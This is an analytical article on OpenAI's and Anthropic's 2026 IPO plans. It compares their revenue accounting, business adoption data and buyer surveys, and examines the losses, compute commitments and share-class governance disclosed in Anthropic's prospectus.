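The news hurt SoftBank, which had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and borrowed $40 billion to help pay for it, with repayment due in March 2027. SoftBank's shares fell more than 12% on 26 June, according to Quartz (2026). An autumn listing might not have let it sell OpenAI shares in time to repay the loan, since a 180-day lock-up would have prevented sales until the end of March or later. But listed shares are easier to borrow against.

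Friar told an all-hands meeting on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue, and Friar told staff not to worry if it listed first: "We are running our own race." She called the IPO "another fundraise". Because the sources were unnamed and OpenAI had announced no date, Dina's claim that this put the 2027 timing on the record goes too far.

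Friar also argued that the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility about when to list, which is only partly true. If Amazon's terms were as Bloomberg described them, OpenAI would receive $35 billion of that money only when it listed or reached the milestone, so waiting could delay more than a quarter of the round. OpenAI could afford to wait a year, but it would eventually need much more money because, according to Quartz, it had committed roughly $600 billion to AI infrastructure through 2030.

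On 12 September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, telling Fortune, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had a lot to do first, including work on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on how companies and governments could cooperate. Fears of AI catastrophe had grown in the days before (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and markets were not the reason for the delay, according to the headline of Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

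Safety may well have been one of Altman's reasons, but it can't explain most of the delay. Reports of a move to 2027 began in June and were about price. In August Friar tied an earlier date to growth. In September Altman ruled out an earlier listing, but by then a 2026 listing would have been hard to arrange for a company that hadn't published a prospectus. Anthropic faced the same public fears about AI and continued with its listing plans.

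### Why Anthropic missed October

Anthropic's reported listing date had been fairly steady. In December 2025 the company told the Financial Times that it hadn't "made any decisions about when or even whether to go public", according to Fortune (2025). In late March, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) gave the first autumn date, citing unnamed sources. By mid-July its banks were setting up investor meetings to gauge demand, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (2026), which cited CNBC. In August there was talk of a September listing.

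On 4 September Wang reported for Reuters that Anthropic had pushed back its listing, with the prospectus now due in late September instead of the following week. The company would begin marketing the shares in mid-October at the earliest and finish a few days before the US midterm elections in November. Wang's sources didn't give a single cause, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The most likely cause of delay was a loan Anthropic was arranging, a revolving credit facility that it could draw on and repay as needed. It had raised its target for the facility from about $10 billion to $15 billion. Analysts, including some from the lending banks, were due to meet the company once the facility was in place. Companies usually leave a few weeks between those meetings and the public prospectus, so a late loan would delay every later step. Anthropic planned a shorter gap because the analysts already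 knew it well.

The schedule had slipped again by 22 October, when Reuters' sources expected the prospectus later that month and the listing in mid-November, after the elections. Reuters gave no reason for the delay. It wasn't an obvious attempt to find a better market, since interest rates had risen and shares in companies that run AI data centres had fallen sharply. The data-centre operator Switch, SoftBank-backed SB Energy and Nscale had all postponed their IPOs. Two people told Reuters that other companies didn't want to compete with Anthropic for investors' money.

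Expectations for Anthropic had also fallen. In early September, some investors were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. In late October, Reuters cited investors who thought the company might be worth $1.5 trillion, still over 50% more than in May. Anthropic published its prospectus four days after that report.

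## Why the two firms' sales figures were hard to compare

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, more than the $65 billion Anthropic had reached in July. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) traced the difference to how the two companies count sales through partners. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales, while Anthropic counts everything the customer pays. The $70 billion figure restated OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a like-for-like comparison.

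### Gross and net revenue

Under US accounting rules, the method a company must use depends on who controls the service before it reaches the customer and who is responsible for delivering it, so companies can't just pick the method that makes them look bigger. Suppose a guest pays $100 for a hotel room through a booking website, which keeps $20. The hotel controls the room and is responsible for providing it, so it has $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. A farmer who sells vegetables to a supermarket for $80 has only $80 of revenue, even if shoppers pay $100 for them, because the supermarket owns the vegetables when it sells them.

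When a business buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as an expense. In certain partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue. Mills cites Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, who attributes the difference to how each company views its role in the sale. Both methods comply with the rules, and since the contracts may well differ, each company could be using the correct method for its own sales.

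Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, and running the model costs the AI company $50.

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's cut | $20 | not shown |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

The profit is the same, but the company that reports net revenue looks smaller and more efficient. It also looks more expensive to investors, because a $600 valuation of this business is 6 times its gross revenue but 7.5 times its net revenue. Reported growth can differ too. If a company sells $100 directly in its first year and adds $100 of cloud sales in its second, its gross revenue doubles but its net revenue rises by only 80%.

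This probably explains much of the gap between the two companies' valuations in the spring, when investors paid about 35 times annualized revenue for OpenAI and 20 times for Anthropic. Raising OpenAI's revenue in the same proportion as in September, from 50 to 70, would lower its multiple to 25. The adjustment should be smaller if partners accounted for less of OpenAI's business in March.

Accounting can't explain Anthropic's lead in second-quarter revenue, though. Cloud companies brought in about 48% of Anthropic's sales, and its net revenue would have been as low as OpenAI's only if they had kept nearly 90% of the money from those sales.

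By September the choice between gross and net revenue mattered more. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's revenue grew 3% to 4% a month in August and September, which would put its September run rate at about $70 billion. That made the two companies roughly level on gross revenue, though OpenAI's gross figure came from unnamed sources, without a breakdown. On net revenue Anthropic was still well ahead, at about $63 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion if the clouds keep 20%. Gross revenue is the better guide to whose models customers are paying for, while net revenue is closer to what each company has left to pay its own bills.

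It also implies that OpenAI's partners keep a large cut, because the $20 billion difference is money that went to them. Even if every OpenAI sale had gone through a partner, partners would have kept 29% of the money. If only half did, partners kept 57% of the money from those sales. That seems too much for a reseller's commission. More likely, a partner runs the models on its own computers and pays OpenAI something like a royalty, which would be a good reason for OpenAI to use the net method.

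### The market reaction

Technology shares fell on 8 October. The Nasdaq index lost 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Shares in companies that supply computing for AI fell further. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 8%, Oracle lost 5.5% and Nvidia lost 2.9%. The market had opened lower, so the report on OpenAI's revenue made an existing decline worse.

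The $70 billion figure had made OpenAI's growth look much faster than it was, so investors who had believed it had reason to be disappointed, even though no customer was paying OpenAI any less than the day before. The run rate of about $40 billion reported in August seems to have been a net figure, since it fits OpenAI's second-quarter revenue. Going from $40 billion to $70 billion in about a month would have been growth of about 75%, compared with about 25% for the actual rise to $50 billion.

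OpenAI also told investors that its run rate had grown 77% in the third quarter. That growth is consistent with the lower figure, because together they imply a starting run rate of about $28 billion, close to the $27 billion a year that second-quarter revenue suggests. Wheatley gives the withdrawn figure as $68 billion and dates it to August, which is hard to reconcile with the $40 billion reported that month.

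### What the Ramp AI Index counts

Payment records avoid this problem because they show what customers pay rather than what sellers book. The best-known set comes from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and bill-paying software. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp's software reads the receipts and bills they upload, and Ramp counts a business as an adopter of OpenAI or Anthropic if it paid that company anything during the month.

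A dentist with one $20 subscription therefore counts as much as a software company that spends $1 million a month. A business that pays both AI companies counts for both, so the percentages aren't market shares, although news reports often call them that. In October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. This means at least 28.6% paid both, or about half of the businesses that paid for AI. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) put the overlap at 52% of businesses using either company.

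*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, points out that the index leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. The index also misses employees who use personal accounts for work. It can overstate use too, because a company can keep paying for subscriptions that its staff rarely open. A purchase of Claude through Amazon is visible only if the bill lists Claude as a separate item. Because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, the index could understate Anthropic's reach.

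Ramp describes its customers as "high-growth" and "tech-forward" compared with American businesses in general, although less than 10% are software start-ups and others include construction firms, schools and churches. About half of Ramp's businesses paid for AI in April. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a nationally representative Census Bureau survey in which only 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the two weeks to early May. The two figures measure different things, but a business that pays for AI every month would normally have used it in the past fortnight too.

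Ramp's data has limited coverage of very large companies. Visa and Shopify use Ramp, but many big corporations manage expenses through other providers, such as American Express, and don't appear in the data, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026).

### Anthropic's lead on Ramp

In April 2025, about 32% of businesses using Ramp paid OpenAI and under 8% paid Anthropic, according to VentureBeat. By July, the figures were 35.1% and 11.1%, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*. Anthropic then gained more than 20 points in nine months and passed OpenAI in April 2026, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Axios was among the outlets that reported the change, in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

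A month later Ramp changed its method to catch more corporate spending on both companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. Subtracting those changes puts OpenAI about a point ahead in April under the new method. So Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI in May, although the overtaking made the news in April and Ramp described Anthropic as "remaining the leader".

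The later figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* for June, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* for July, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* for August and data page for September. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, old method | 34.4% | 32.3% | Anthropic by 2.1 points |
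| April, new method | 38.5% | 39.6% | OpenAI by 1.1 |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | Anthropic by 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Anthropic by 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Anthropic by 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Anthropic by 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | Anthropic by 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Anthropic by 4.2 |

These are the figures Ramp first published. It later lowered both companies' August figures by about 0.3 points, so monthly changes of that size mean little.

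OpenAI kept its customers over these months, but its share was almost flat while Anthropic's kept rising. Kitson reported in late August that OpenAI was winning back ground, which makes more sense as a description of revenue, since the table shows OpenAI's deficit growing through July and August. OpenAI's run rate rose 77% in the third quarter while its share of Ramp's businesses rose by about one point. Nearly all the growth must therefore have come from customers spending more or from customers outside Ramp's data, and the adoption figures measure neither.

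Ramp also publishes spending figures, which should be more useful, but they fluctuate. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic received 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from 40% in early December. First-time buyers tend to start small, so this was a better sign of where demand was heading than of which firm had more of it.

Another measure is token spending by businesses that use Ramp's software to track their AI bills. Anthropic's share was 51.3% in the last full week of September and 60.5% four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Given the rise in total token spending, these shares imply that spending on Anthropic rose about 28% and spending on OpenAI fell about 14%. Yet Kharazian reported that token spending in October as a whole grew 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI. A single week is evidently too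 short to show which firm is winning. Ramp also warns that these businesses aren't representative of all AI spending on its platform.

Slash's card payment data gives a slightly different history from Ramp's. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reported that Anthropic "retook" the lead in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in Slash's data shortly before, when Ramp's data already showed Anthropic ahead. Slash measured only card payments, while Ramp also includes invoices, which big customers are more likely to use.

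### A few heavy spenders

Customer counts are a poor guide to revenue because a few customers spend most of the money. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. That 1% is at most about 850 businesses. In September, the median business that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee, while the median business in the top 1% spent $9,568 per employee. SaaStr worked out that a 100-person company in the top group spends about as much as 600 typical companies of the same size. If such a company moved its work from Claude to GPT but kept one Claude subscription, Anthropic would lose nearly $1 million a month, but Ramp's adoption figure for Anthropic wouldn't change.

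Spending by this group fell 9.7% in August, according to Ramp's first estimate. Kharazian called the drop a "crack in the AI thesis" in an interview with Fortune (2026), because investors were counting on the heaviest users to keep spending more and on everyone else to follow.

The fall in spending was probably real, but the figures are unreliable. As late transactions came in, Ramp raised its estimate of the top group's July spending per employee from about $7,400 to about $8,000, and by the autumn to $9,873. These revisions increased the July figure by a third, far more than the drop that worried people. The revised data still show a 13% fall in August, but spending recovered most of that in September and reached a new high of about $10,200 in October. Total AI spending also reached a peak that month, up by only 1.65%. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after July as well, which suggests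 that the index had picked up a change in the wider market.

Kharazian mostly blames falling prices, but accepts that engineers' August holidays may have contributed. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. In the four weeks to 23 October, the businesses whose tokens Ramp tracks used 37% more tokens but spent only 9% more. These customers aren't abandoning AI, but sellers need usage to grow very fast to make up for price cuts of that size.

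Businesses also resisted the most expensive models. A month after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the model made up 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company. Kharazian concluded that Anthropic had found the limit of what businesses would pay, though one month of data may be too little to support that. Kitson reports that Kharazian also pointed to strict legal requirements on data storage. Anthropic had told customers it would keep their data for 30 days, which could put off a bank or a law firm at any price.

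Much of the optimism about AI revenue depends on new kinds of work. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, though Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper models.

The 80% figure covers only Ramp's customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many others, so it doesn't establish SaaStr's claim that a few hundred heavy spenders provide most of the AI companies' revenue. Token use also casts doubt on SaaStr's description of these spenders as companies with agents "running around the clock". *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Agents may do long jobs, but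 employees still seem to start most of them during working hours.

### Surveys of corporate buyers

Surveys can cover the large corporations that Ramp mostly misses, but two of the most quoted surveys come from venture capital firms that have invested in one of the competitors.

In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, the Anthropic investor, surveyed 150 technical leaders at AI start-ups and large companies, and found that OpenAI's share of the market for business use of models through the API had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, with Anthropic now first, as BigDATAwire (2025) reported. Menlo Ventures (2025) published a fuller report that December, with an asterisk beside Anthropic's name. The next annual edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), compares the two years' shares of companies' API spending:

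| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

OpenAI also gained share, so Anthropic's rise came at the expense of Google and smaller suppliers. Menlo's figures cover only API spending, not the seats that companies buy for their staff. ChatGPT's fame should help OpenAI most with seats, so leaving them out favours Anthropic even if Menlo did everything properly. Menlo had an obvious interest in Anthropic's share price when it published the report on 3 November, about two weeks before the shares began trading.

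The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found the opposite. Around the start of 2026 it polled 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to The Decoder. The poll found that OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models, and that 78% of the companies used its models in live products or operations. For Anthropic, 44% of the companies did so, or 63% including those still testing its models.

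Each investor thus found its own company ahead. Both could have been honest, since a16z asked only very large companies about all their spending on models, while Menlo measured API spending and had included AI start-ups, which buy a lot through the API, in its earlier survey. OpenAI also led among bigger companies in surveys by firms without such a stake, at least in number of customers. Enterprise Technology Research, a research firm, surveyed about 500 people in March 2026 and found that 56% of companies were using OpenAI and planned to continue, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SaaStr. The figure for Claude was 48%, up from 21% a year earlier. In a panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies run by the data firm Yipit and quoted by a16z, OpenAI was near 85% and Anthropic near 55%.

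These surveys suggest that more large companies were paying OpenAI in early 2026, but that Anthropic's customers were using far more through the API. However, the surveys are old for this market. The executives in the a16z survey expected Anthropic to get 18% of their model spending in 2026. Anthropic's total revenue passed OpenAI's within months, so either those executives badly underestimated Anthropic or their companies were unlike its other customers.

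| Measure | What it counts | Who leads | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue, second quarter of 2026 | All sales, consumers included | Anthropic, $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion | Favours Anthropic, which books cloud sales gross |
| Gross annualized revenue, September | One month's customer payments, projected over a year | About level, near $70 billion each | OpenAI's figure comes from unnamed sources; Anthropic's is an estimate |
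| Ramp adoption, October | Businesses that paid anything in the month | Anthropic, 44.8% to 40.6% | Tilts to technology-minded firms; few very large ones |
| Ramp token spending, one week in October | Money spent on tokens | Anthropic, 60.5% to 35.1% | Small, unrepresentative sample with big weekly swings |
| Menlo Ventures survey, 2026 | Companies' API spending | Anthropic, 55% to 31% | Anthropic investor; leaves out seats |
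| a16z survey, around the start of 2026 | Large companies' spending on models | OpenAI, with about 56% | OpenAI investor; only 100 executives |
| Enterprise Technology Research survey, March 2026 | Companies using each firm and planning to continue | OpenAI, 56% to 48% | Ignores how much each company spends |

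## What Anthropic's prospectus disclosed in October 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It was the first from a leading lab whose whole business is AI, since SpaceX's earlier prospectus had covered xAI as one part of a rocket company. The prospectus has 335 pages, 94 of them about risks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post by a former employee of Goldman Sachs, one of the two lead banks.

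The first version lacked some of the numbers investors most wanted. Its accounts stopped at the end of June, and Rijo noted that it gave total compute commitments as "more than $" followed by an empty space. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited third-quarter accounts and a total for the commitments.

### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that usage charges brought in $13.1 billion of this, which leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions.

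By 30 September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from 950 a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Rijo points out that the count includes "prosumers" as well as organisations, though individuals who spend that much on Claude are presumably running businesses.

Anthropic depends less on its very largest customers than it did in 2025. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue that year, according to a Reuters report on the September draft, cited in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, five customers made up about a quarter. But those five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, while the two paid roughly $0.5 billion each in all of 2025. Customers spending that much have a strong reason to keep testing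 cheaper models.

Few customers have committed to staying with Anthropic. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn, which is less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, so it evidently sees this as a problem. Companies that charge by usage often have the same problem, and so far the Anthropic customers who were free to leave have mostly spent more.

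The accounts also give a rough upper limit on what Anthropic pays cloud companies to resell Claude. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the half-year. That figure presumably includes the cloud companies' share of gross sales. Sales through those companies were about $7.8 billion. Even if all the spending had gone to them, they would have kept about 41% of those sales, and the true share must be well below that.

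### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, about five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a start-up borrows $100 with a note that the lender can exchange for 10 shares, which are worth $10 each at the time. A year later, new investors pay $50 a share. The note is now worth at least $500, because the lender could exchange it for 10 shares worth $50 each. If the start-up reports the note at its current value, its debt rises from $100 to $500 and it records a $400 loss. This loss comes from the higher share price and involves no cash payment.

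The same thing happened to Anthropic. By May its valuation was two and a half times what it had been in February, and it recorded $72.4 billion of losses on convertible notes and similar instruments.

That leaves $8.3 billion of the net loss. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to note purchase agreements, under which a company promises to issue notes later. A promise to sell at an old price also becomes more expensive as the shares gain value. The $8.8 billion and the operating loss of only $693 million add up to more than $8.3 billion, so Anthropic must have had about $1.1 billion of other income, probably interest on its cash.

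| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure | −8.95 |
| Personnel | −3.15 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.2 |
| Other operating expenses | −1.7 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Note purchase agreements | −8.8 |
| Other income (by subtraction) | about +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

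These charges reflect a real loss to the other shareholders, who in the example end up with a smaller part of the company because the lender gets $500 of shares for $100. The charges stop once the notes become shares. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's notes as "already de facto converted", but that was premature in accounting terms, since the company recorded another $21.9 billion of such charges in the third quarter.

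Reports that Anthropic had made a profit were also correct. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, after losing about $1.7 billion in the first. For the half-year, it reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. That figure excludes about $2.3 billion in stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

Cash flow looked better still. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and it spent just $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, according to Tully. Mowshowitz calls the company "profitable" on this basis, which seems generous. Cash flow leaves out stock-based pay, which is a cost to shareholders, and Franzen reports that Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of customer payments and supplier bills. The operating loss is probably the best single measure of the business. By that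 measure, Anthropic roughly broke even while its revenue grew 14-fold, after an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025.

Kahn puts the direct cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If that's right, most of the $8.95 billion spent on computing went to developing models. Kahn's figure for research computing is $9.7 billion, which can't be right because it exceeds the total spent on computing. That figure may be the whole research budget, including researchers' pay.

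### Slower growth and dearer computing

Before publishing its third-quarter accounts, Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Some people accused the company of hiding the quarter by leaving the accounts out of its first filing. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because 26 days is too short to prepare accounts to the standard of an S-1. The amended filing came a week later, well before investors had to decide on a price, and its figures were slightly better than the preview.

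| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the quarter before | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure | about $5.6 billion | about $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.24 billion | $2.46 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Most of Anthropic's 47% growth in three months seems to have happened before August. Its run rate was already above $65 billion at the end of July. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, only 4% more, even though the quarter includes all of August and September.

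The run rate grew by about 15% a month from May to July. If July's sales were one-twelfth of $65 billion and that growth had continued, sales for the quarter would have been about $18.8 billion. The actual total fits growth of about 4% a month in August and September, close to SaaStr's outside estimate.

Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. Cheaper models may also have encouraged some of that usage, so the effect could be smaller. Most of the slowdown must have come from usage growing less quickly. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, while Anthropic told investors in the prospectus to expect growth to decline over time.

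Costs worried investors too. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Parekh shows this falling to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, which suggested the business would become more profitable as it grew. It then rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and computing costs by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue went to computing.

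Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The short-term contracts made up about half of its spending on computing that quarter. Anthropic said they cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

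The explanation holds up, since Anthropic would have made a small operating profit if the short-term computing had cost 12% less or the donation charge had been 30% smaller. But the adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, still fell. Whether it recovers depends on how soon cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

### Compute commitments

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than it has ever earned. The reported total rose from $518 billion to $895.4 billion in about five weeks, partly because Anthropic signed more contracts and partly because the two figures included different things.

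| Total | Where it appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters on the September draft | Spending with six partners over a decade |
| $630 billion | Tully, 27 October | Seven large service contracts and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz and Parekh, 28 October | Commitments across the first public filing |
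| $895.4 billion | Amendment No. 1, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September |

The largest commitment is about $161 billion in leases, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, for computers built around Google's AI chips. Anthropic has also committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Agreements with xAI could add as much as $84.5 billion by 2029, but Anthropic can cancel most of that.

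Anthropic expects to make another $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments on top of its $895.4 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, the investment site AdValorem reported in *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). That leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments.

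The payments stretch over many years, so the amounts due soon are more useful than the total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace.

To keep computing at 58% of revenue while making those payments, Anthropic would need revenue of about $120 billion over the 12 months. Revenue would have to grow roughly 8% a month from September's level. At late summer's growth rate of 4% a month, revenue would total about $92 billion, and the payments would equal three-quarters of that. These estimates are rough because some of the money may go on deposits or on equipment whose cost Anthropic would spread over several years in its accounts, and because Anthropic may also buy computing that isn't in the $69.8 billion.

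Anthropic could survive a bad year because it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Tully puts this at $122 billion). That is enough for nearly two years of payments at that rate, and the IPO would bring in more. The later years are harder to judge. According to AdValorem, Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $100 billion a year.

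A shortfall in demand would hurt profits because the costs wouldn't fall with sales. Suppose a company expects revenue of $100, has promised to pay $60 for computing and has $25 of other costs, leaving a profit of $15. If customers spend only $80, it still owes $60 for computing and loses $5. If it paid only for the computing it used, it would owe $48 and still make $7.

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic wrote of its contract with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The company also warned that missing certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements, force it to repay debt early and threaten its access to computing, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

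Kahn sees a mismatch because Anthropic's customers can leave but Anthropic can't drop its suppliers. Anthropic accepts the point, and wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. But signing fewer contracts is also risky. Anthropic admits that it previously underestimated how much computing it would need, and Franzen reports that cloud companies have sometimes refused to sell it as much as it wanted. Anthropic needed the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing because it had too little under contract.

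So far, the accounts show evidence of a shortage of computing capacity and no evidence of a surplus. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will need even more capacity than it has committed to buy. He may be right, but his view assumes that demand will keep growing, and the commitments are so large that a few years of ordinary growth would be a serious problem for the company.

In some new data centres run by other companies, Anthropic will also lease or buy the chips and pay for the equipment itself. Tully estimates that chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic hopes this will replace short-term computing with something cheaper, but it will take on the risk, which cloud companies used to bear, that the chips will be out of date before they have earned back their cost.

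### Who controls the company

People who buy Anthropic's shares get a claim on its profits but little say in how it's run. The company has five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
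| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class N probably lets Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic without having much power over it. Rijo adds that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect most of the directors, so Anthropic may skip some of the usual requirements for an independent board. These arrangements were unchanged in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from two days before trading began.

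The structure gives Anthropic a lot of room to put safety ahead of profit. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model because it seemed dangerous, shareholders couldn't vote out the majority of the board, and directors could point to their legal duty to weigh the public benefit. Anthropic made a similar decision in its dispute with the Pentagon, when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and lost government business as a result.

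But the structure doesn't require Anthropic to choose safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run the company while they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. The Trust would take over only once enough founders had left. If this reading is right, the arrangement protects Anthropic from outside shareholders much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders and staff, who own a lot of stock themselves.

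Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. It's hard to know who is right until the trustees and the founders disagree about a decision with a lot of money at stake.

The November amendment adds a warning about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules on the safeguards it needs as its models improve. Rijo reports that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring extra safety requirements. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. On that reading, the extra requirements would take effect just when following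 them would most hurt Anthropic's ability to compete.

Mowshowitz also found little sign that Anthropic would slow down alone. The company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but it wants other measures to slow frontier development to apply to the whole industry. This position is reasonable, since a company that stops by itself may lose its customers to OpenAI. But it limits what investors, and everyone else, should expect the governance structure to achieve.

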